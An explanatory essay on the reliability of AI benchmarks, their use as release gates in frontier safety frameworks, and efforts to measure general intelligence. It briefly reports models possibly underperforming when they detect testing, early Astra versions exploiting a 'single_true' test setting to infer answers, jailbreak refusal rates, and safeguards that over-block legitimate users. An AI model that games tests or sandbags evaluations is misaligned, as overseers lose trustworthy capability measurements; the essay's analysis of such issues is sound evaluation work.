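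The reply works only for rankings. If three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on an old test and 78%, 72% and 66% on a new one, both tests rank them in the same order. The new test's harder images lower every model's score, and the shared loss largely cancels out when the models are compared. A researcher choosing which model to build on would therefore make the same choice with either test. But the two tests give figures 12 points apart for the share of photographs the best model gets right, and there is no special reason to think either test represents the world's photographs.

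ImageNet's scoring rule makes the absolute numbers even harder to interpret. A model could name five classes and got full credit if one matched the label. For a photograph of a dog sitting in a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full credit, but two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get none. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label.

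When experts allowed several labels per image, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, but the gaps between them shrank. Small distortions of the images also made scores fall sharply. ImageNet scores therefore support the claim that later models classified images better than earlier ones, but they are weaker evidence of how much better, and very weak evidence of how well the models would classify distorted images.

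### Language models and unequal preparation

Classic benchmarks supplied both the training data and the test. Developers of language models collect their own training data and often don't disclose it, so one model may beat another because its method is better or because it was trained more on that kind of test.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) try to separate the two. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. This differs from contamination because the test questions need not leak, and they do not regard it as cheating. For example, some developers add question-and-answer material to the training data, and others choose the data mixture that scores best on benchmarks.

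They ran 56 openly available models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing used in training, *cₑ* is the level of computing below which models only guess, *r* is the score from guessing, α is a slope, and ε is random noise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal computing. The estimate of θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

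Then they gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for one test and 600,000 mathematics problems for the other. The advantage fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The extra training improved the older models far more, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

The results suggest that real differences between models remain even after heavy practice. Compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after the extra training, up from 94% before, so the stronger models were still ahead.

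Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers gave practice to copies of older models, which then scored about 9 points higher than the unpractised originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Further practice for both groups closed the gaps. The second experiment used two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, on which newer models had no advantage. These benchmarks check which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models pulled ahead by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem mainly to have become better at taking multiple-choice tests.

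This is more damaging than anything in the ImageNet studies, because unequal preparation changes the order of the models and not just their scores. Before the correction, a family of models called Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, while the Pythia models seemed to be guessing. After it, all three followed much the same trend. The apparent progress since November 2023, for a given amount of computing, shrank to about a sixth. (The newer models had improved in a different way. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, roughly matched a Llama 2 model with 70 billion, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run.)

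If unequal practice scrambles model rankings, giving every model the same practice should make different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Without the shared practice, the average was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better roughly three times in four. Even among the mathematics benchmarks, agreement was only 0.55. When every model first trained on each benchmark's practice data, the overall average rose to 0.76, or agreement about seven times in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

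The gain does not seem to be a by-product of the extra training, because how well a base model predicted ordinary text before that training also predicted how well it did on the benchmarks afterwards. But the study left out six benchmarks on which the extra training gave odd results, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models, and this may have made the agreement look somewhat better than it is. Most of the 24 benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the result would hold for the largest models or for long tasks like those in SWE-bench, where the choice of harness can also change the models' ranking.

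The correction also changes what a benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues say that corrected results show a model's potential, and that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model that someone plans to use as it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. A coach comparing two training methods would want all the runners to have spent the same time at altitude, but a spectator predicting the winner can ignore how they prepared.

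Outsiders usually can't apply the correction to the leading commercial models, because it requires freely training every model in the comparison. Publishing results task by task would be easier, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example of why it is needed. A set of recent models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than older models had scored on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro is meant to be harder. Readers cannot tell from the averages alone whether the newer models were more capable or had seen the questions. Results for each task could help expose leaked or faulty questions, but they would not by themselves reveal that a developer had trained its model on thousands of similar questions.

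## The case for benchmarks as release gates

A test that underrates two models can still show a researcher which is better. A developer deciding whether a finished model is too dangerous to release as it stands needs more than a ranking. It needs to know roughly how much the model can do in absolute terms, and absolute scores are the least trustworthy results that benchmarks produce.

The main argument for using benchmarks as release gates, despite their flaws, is that a company can set the rules before it knows the results. At that point, nobody knows whether a strict rule will delay a profitable product. After the test, people who want to release the model can usually find something wrong with a test that went against them, and they may even be right, as the history of SWE-bench shows. But if the company has already chosen the test, the score that counts as a warning and the response to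 that warning, it has to openly break its own rule to release the model anyway. That alone can make an imperfect rule worth having.

Companies write these rules into frontier safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies that had published a framework.

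Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give further reasons for deciding in advance. Other high-risk industries became safer partly by learning from accidents, but even a first AI-assisted biological attack might do irreversible harm. Dangerous capabilities may also appear before anyone has built safeguards against them. And if a limit is written down, outsiders can compare later versions with it and see when a company relaxes its standards.

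### From threat model to safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 framework illustrates how a gate works from start to finish. It begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In one threat model, someone with only basic technical training uses AI to make a known biological weapon.

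The company then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make that outcome meaningfully more likely. A model is High in biology if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. These thresholds describe what people could do with a model, and no benchmark measures that directly.

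OpenAI tests for a bottleneck, a skill without which the plan would fail. It suspects that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes four indicator tests of this skill. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached High. For three tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score experts get when their most common answer to each question counts as their joint answer.

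| Indicator test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as successes because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, well below the threshold, but it refused or sidestepped another 16, and counting those as successes puts it above. A researcher comparing two training methods would be unlikely to mark a blank answer as correct, but a safety team has good reason to, since an attacker may find a way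 around the refusals.

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High in biology. The company said that two of the tests might be saturated and that laboratory studies with people could still change the conclusion.

Studies like these belong to the next step, deeper testing. OpenAI can ask experts to try to misuse the model, or pay for outside evaluations. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's guide, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes a sequence that runs from cheap tests to expensive ones. A developer may first use general benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, to compare the new model with an older one it already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can stop there. Otherwise it tests whether the model can remove bottlenecks to carrying out a threat. If the model seems able to, the developer can simulate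 much of the threat, for example by comparing how often novices complete the steps with the model's help and how often other novices do so without it.

People then make the decision. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and recommends what to do, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The group may consider all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, but the company has fixed in advance which question the group must answer and what follows from each answer.

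If the group decides that a model is High, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. If the model is Critical, the company must have them even during development.

The safeguards need their own tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With an 8.5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still succeed at least once about five times in six. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, such as stricter limits for suspicious accounts and separate programs that look for abuse.

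### Why "cannot rule out" is such a common verdict

A gate can fail by letting a dangerous model through or by restricting a harmless one. Suppose a company thinks the first mistake would be 50 times as bad as the second, and let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Treating the model as safe then has an expected loss of 50*p*, and treating it as dangerous has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The second is lower whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%, so the company should apply the safeguards even if it is 97% sure that they are unnecessary.

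Given these consequences, a developer should take precautions unless it has strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous, and such evidence is hard to get.

Imagine that testers give a model 30 attempts at breaking into a well-protected system and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

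(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

In other words, 30 straight failures are compatible with a model that succeeds almost one time in ten. To push the limit below 1%, the testers need enough attempts, *n*, that 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 attempts

Even a 1% success rate may not be very reassuring, because a model with that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. An attacker can make that many if each attempt takes little time or money.

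The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would. If all 300 attempts used the same poor harness, they give little evidence about what the model could do with a better one, which attackers may later find. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

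Developers can avoid most of this arithmetic by using a test that is much easier than the real threat. A model that can't find a simple flaw in a practice program is very unlikely to break into a bank, and a few dozen failures are enough to show this. Such tests were sufficient for years. As late as April 2025, OpenAI could say that its most advanced models weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. When models began to pass the easy tests, developers lost their simplest way to rule out danger.

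### Words and numbers in company policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all define their thresholds in words. METR quotes a version of Anthropic's policy with one threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Google DeepMind identifies the main routes to severe harm, then the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for each. It calls these sets Critical Capability Levels.

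Meta also defines its thresholds by what a model would help someone do. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes no fixed set of evaluations. Scores trigger more testing. For example, once a model reaches a certain standard of coding, the company would typically examine its potential for cyberattacks.

xAI and Magic, which develops coding models, rely much more heavily on numerical benchmarks, according to METR. Their approach has an obvious appeal. Anyone can check whether a model has passed a stated score on a public test, and a company that names the score has less room to argue with the result.

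But a numerical threshold is only as reliable as the test it is based on. If a company had tied its gate to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, some models might have passed partly because they had memorised answers, while others might have fallen short because of faulty tests. A threshold also doesn't bind a company if the policy around it is loose. xAI says it "may utilize" its quantitative thresholds, and Magic calls its capability levels "illustrative".

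OpenAI's approach is a compromise that defines the threshold in words and uses test scores as signs that a model may have reached it. When a test stops working, the company can replace it and keep the threshold. The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge whether the scores are still good evidence that a model has reached the threshold.

### Benchmarks in the law

Lawmakers have also mostly defined their thresholds in words. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, including testing the model and reducing its risks, on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed to fall into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It is up to the provider to argue that a model above this threshold is an exception.

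The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must take into account. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing used in training, the kinds of input and output, and the number of business and other users. They also include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, though the annex doesn't specify any benchmark or score. Under that heading, it mentions how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use.

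Benchmark results help the Commission because computing is easy to count but a poor guide to ability. An 8-billion-parameter model can match an older one with 70 billion, so a fixed limit on computing may miss a capable small model. High scores give the Commission grounds for designating such a model, though the Commission must still weigh them alongside other considerations.

Other rules require developers to set their own thresholds. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework explaining how they define and assess these thresholds. A company that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not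 yet reached.

### What the gates did in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI said that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The scores behind this warning came from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

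In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution. OpenAI's framework reserves High for models that automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A practice exercise can't establish that a model does either. The scores showed that models were improving quickly, but someone had to judge that a lower rating was no longer safe. The High rating led to safeguards, which OpenAI says it strengthened with each later launch, but didn't block the release.

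Astra was a more serious case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinions. While still running its tests, the company isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

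By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control.

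A Critical rating is largely about flaws that nobody has found yet, so recalling published ones is not enough. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. In this test, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack. They supervised the model but were not allowed to share ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

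Irregular, a security company, ran separate tests. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successes included new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. (Seven failures don't rule out much. By the same arithmetic as before, they leave open a success rate of up to 35% on similar challenges.)

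The evidence left room to argue that Astra was not Critical. One route to that rating requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the other requires novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI's experts had tested two targets, and the outside testers had seen the best-protected ones withstand attack. The benchmark scores showed how far Astra had moved beyond earlier models, but they could not determine how many systems count as "many". OpenAI judged the evidence sufficient for the rating. Leaning that way is right if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

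Astra's other ratings relied more directly on scores. It fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, below the indicative threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it was not High in AI self-improvement. It also scored below the threshold on all four current tests for Critical in biology. On one, predicting how changes to a virus's shell affect its assembly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

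Even so, these numbers depend a good deal on judgement. OpenAI admits it had difficulty setting thresholds for the three newest biology tests, and it settled on preliminary ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake other users' legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with security. Some of the people affected defend computer systems for a living, so false alarms can also make the world less safe. A company that ignores this will overestimate how much worse too little caution is than too much.

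Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in biology. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), several Anthropic models came close to thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. The available biology tests could neither exclude nor prove a high risk. Anthropic did activate its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed revised thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

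### Vague thresholds, rewritten policies and tests that run out

If a threshold is vague, people who want to release a model can wait for the results and then argue about what the words mean. This would undo much of the benefit of deciding in advance. The frameworks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause.

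*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, singles out the cyber thresholds, calling High "pretty vague" and Critical "extremely high". It warns that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Thresholds described in words can also lead to quite precise tests, as OpenAI's biology scores show. But a company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54%, so much of the vagueness is avoidable. OpenAI could start by publishing its indicative thresholds before it tests a model. It introduced three of the Critical biology tests in the same document that reported Astra's scores on them, so outsiders have to trust that it chose the thresholds first.

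A company can also rewrite its own release rule. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the automatic pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

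Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping development while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The person who led the policy's rewrite adds, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly, but thinks that the company broke promises people had relied on and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other.

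OpenAI's framework also came under pressure when a model approached its highest level, Critical. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have been Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated Astra as Critical and was specifying the safeguards as it went, but this is close to the improvisation that a framework should prevent.

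The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and announce the change. It must also avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

A company can always change its own rules, but publishing them makes the change visible. Anthropic had to explain why it dropped the pause, and critics could quote the old promise against it. If the company had relied on private judgement, it could have made the same choice without anyone noticing. Outside checks can make such changes harder. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. SB 53 helps less, because it penalises a company for violating its framework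 but doesn't stop it from writing a weaker one.

Anthropic's reversal also exposes a weakness in the logic of "cannot rule out". If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, a 2% chance of danger justifies the precaution. But that ratio depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Extra filters are a small burden, while a pause could make a company lose its place among the leaders. If the company thinks missing a danger is only twice as bad as pausing for nothing, it should pause only when the probability of danger is above one in three, so it will rarely pause because of tests that leave the matter open. Gates based on uncertain tests therefore work best when the required response is a small burden or when competitors face the same rule.

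Companies sometimes act on safety concerns even when doing so is expensive. OpenAI said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now requires safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release, and it has begun to write safety cases. The reviews cover how the model behaves and how well its safeguards work, as well as what it can do.

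Finally, models can become too capable for the tests to measure. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag exercise and another benchmark that it used to assess High capability in cybersecurity, because models had saturated both. Nobody can use a saturated test to show that a model lacks a skill, so every new model gets the verdict "cannot rule out", regardless of its ability.

When a model scores near a benchmark's ceiling, the gate fails fairly safely, because the score leads to safeguards or deeper tests instead of an unprotected release. Harder tests also exist. In an internal OpenAI test based on the kinds of software that help contain the company's models, Astra broke into only 10 of the 22 targets.

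But harder tests have faults too. In one retired biology test, models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one in each set of five would. Some early versions of Astra inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true".

The tests least likely to become too easy for new models use real targets and expert supervisors, and outsiders can rarely repeat them. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because other copies might still have the same flaws. That was responsible, but it means that outsiders cannot check the expert tests behind the Critical rating, although they can run ExploitBench, whose result OpenAI itself distrusted.

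## The dispute over benchmarks as measures of general intelligence

Nobody can list every task that a generally intelligent system should be able to do, so anyone who cites a benchmark as evidence of general intelligence has to explain why success on some tasks is evidence of ability on the rest. A company that sets a release gate doesn't have this problem, because it can list the dangers that worry it and test for each one.

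Researchers have proposed at least three credible ways to measure general intelligence in AI. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test how well a system handles tasks it hasn't prepared for. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues test AI systems on the same range of mental abilities that psychologists test in people. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an estimate of one underlying ability.

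### Intelligence as efficient learning

Early AI researchers worked on chess because people need planning, memory and reasoning to play it, and the researchers assumed that a machine would need these too. Engineers later built machines that won by shortcuts that had little to do with human thinking. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that also work elsewhere. A developer can give a machine the same skill by building in knowledge of the game or supplying enormous amounts of practice. In Chollet's example, a program stores a huge table of situations and responses, and uses the response for the stored situation closest to the current one. With enough entries it could master any video game, yet it would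 be nearly helpless in a game it had no entries for.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some detail, his measure averages this quantity over a chosen range of tasks:

value of the task × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when the test situations differ more from those the system has practised on. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, their totals of knowledge and experience are 20 and 1,000. The measure divides by these totals, so the faster learner counts as 50 times as intelligent on that task.

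Chollet defines these units with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. The definition is precise but hard to apply, because nobody can calculate how much information about a task a large language model already contained, especially when its developer keeps the training data secret.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet could largely accept this, since he wanted a definition that researchers could build a test on and doesn't claim that his is the one true definition.

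### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in the original ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to delete every shape except the largest. Chollet wanted a test that relied only on knowledge people seem to be born with, such as the sense that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, and simple notions of number and space. He ruled out language and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

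The first version remained difficult for about five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's spending limit. Writing for ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, Chollet called this a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. But he said he did not think o3 was AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles. By summer 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle.

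ARC-AGI-2 was a response to systems that had beaten the first version with large amounts of computing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, gives 24% as the best result in the 2025 competition, on puzzles that people still found easy. (That figure is for a competition entry in 2025, and it says little about the strongest models of 2026.)

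ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with interactive environments that come without instructions, so a system has to act to find out what the goal is. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve every environment, while the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

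Believers in imminent AGI may see this as moving the goalposts, because each time a model passes, the organisation denies that passing was enough and writes a harder test. Chollet anticipated this complaint in 2019, writing that people who make it confuse intelligence with its products. If an engineer writes a program that solves one type of IQ question, the intelligence belongs to the engineer. In his view, no skill demonstrates intelligence by itself except learning across a broad range of tasks.

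That reply is sound, but it also limits what ARC-AGI can prove. Once ARC Prize publishes a type of puzzle, developers can practise on it, and Chollet himself says practice can raise a score without a gain in intelligence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version and, in the original edition of ARC Prize's paper, 0.37% on the third. The drop shows that skill at one kind of novelty may not carry over to another, at least not right away, so the 98% shouldn't be read as a general ability to cope with novelty. It doesn't show that the 98% was meaningless, because the third version requires exploring an environment, which takes abilities that static puzzles don't test.

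The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months is harder to interpret. Models may have become much better at exploring unfamiliar environments, developers may have trained them on similar environments, or both. ARC-AGI probably works best as a test of how models handle novelty in the first weeks after a new version of the benchmark appears.

Even near-perfect scores do not establish what a model has learned. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to the original puzzles to examine whether a model that produces the right grid can also reuse the rule in closely related applications. For example, a child who has understood "keep only the largest shape" should be able to use that rule in other tasks besides filling in one grid.

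Accuracy also leaves out efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and presented this as support for Chollet's approach. The support is weaker than it seems, because the survey compared systems by cost and performance, while Chollet's measure counts knowledge and experience. He treats efficiency in computing, time and energy as a separate matter. A system could be cheap to run because its developer had already given it a vast amount of practice.

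*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the further objection that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A system could know more than an educated adult about medicine, law and history and still do badly on it. Whether such a system lacks general intelligence or only skill at grid puzzles depends on the definition of intelligence one starts with.

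### A battery of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) answers that question by defining AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI, so the definition appeals to people who otherwise disagree widely.

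Hendrycks and colleagues measure general intelligence using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten of the broad abilities and made each worth 10 points.

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
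|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A model earns points on tasks that the definition describes, and examiners can test those tasks with whatever materials are best at the time. A model can earn one of the science points by getting top marks in two American school physics exams, provided it hasn't memorised the answers. For long-term memory, an examiner might ask the model to recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation. The definition doesn't depend on any one dataset, so a leaked or faulty dataset would do less damage than it did to SWE-bench Verified.

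The profile shows weaknesses that an ordinary benchmark can hide. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may still seem to remember a project because its user pastes the whole project into every conversation. This takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect it to fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated context.

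The total score is more doubtful than the profile. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system with 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage would earn 9 points for the pair, even though it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give a similar example of a system that totals 90% but has a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

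"A Definition of AGI" compares intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but its scoring adds up points, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. If it multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead, a single zero would reduce the whole result to zero. GPT-5 has at least one zero, so its score would fall from 57% to 0% with no change in what it can do.

Chollet's deeper objection is that psychologists learned what their tests measure by giving them to people, and those findings may not hold for machines. A person who repeats a long string of digits backwards is using working memory, but a machine may use a method that doesn't help with any other task. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions and using similar but distinct ones, which would catch a model that had memorised the answers but not one that had been trained on thousands of exercises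 of the same kind. The battery is therefore good evidence of which human abilities a model can imitate, but weaker evidence of what it would do on a task outside the battery.

### One ability from many benchmarks

Epoch AI doesn't begin with a theory of intelligence. Its Epoch Capabilities Index takes the scores of many models on many benchmarks and finds the numbers that best explain them. Each model *m* gets one capability, *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, *α*_b, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is:

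score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (Cₘ − D_b)))

The formula predicts a score of 50% when a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, it predicts 73% for a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 88% for one 20 points above. Because the formula links all the benchmarks, Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take. Epoch can also track progress for longer than any one benchmark stays useful. It has published scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

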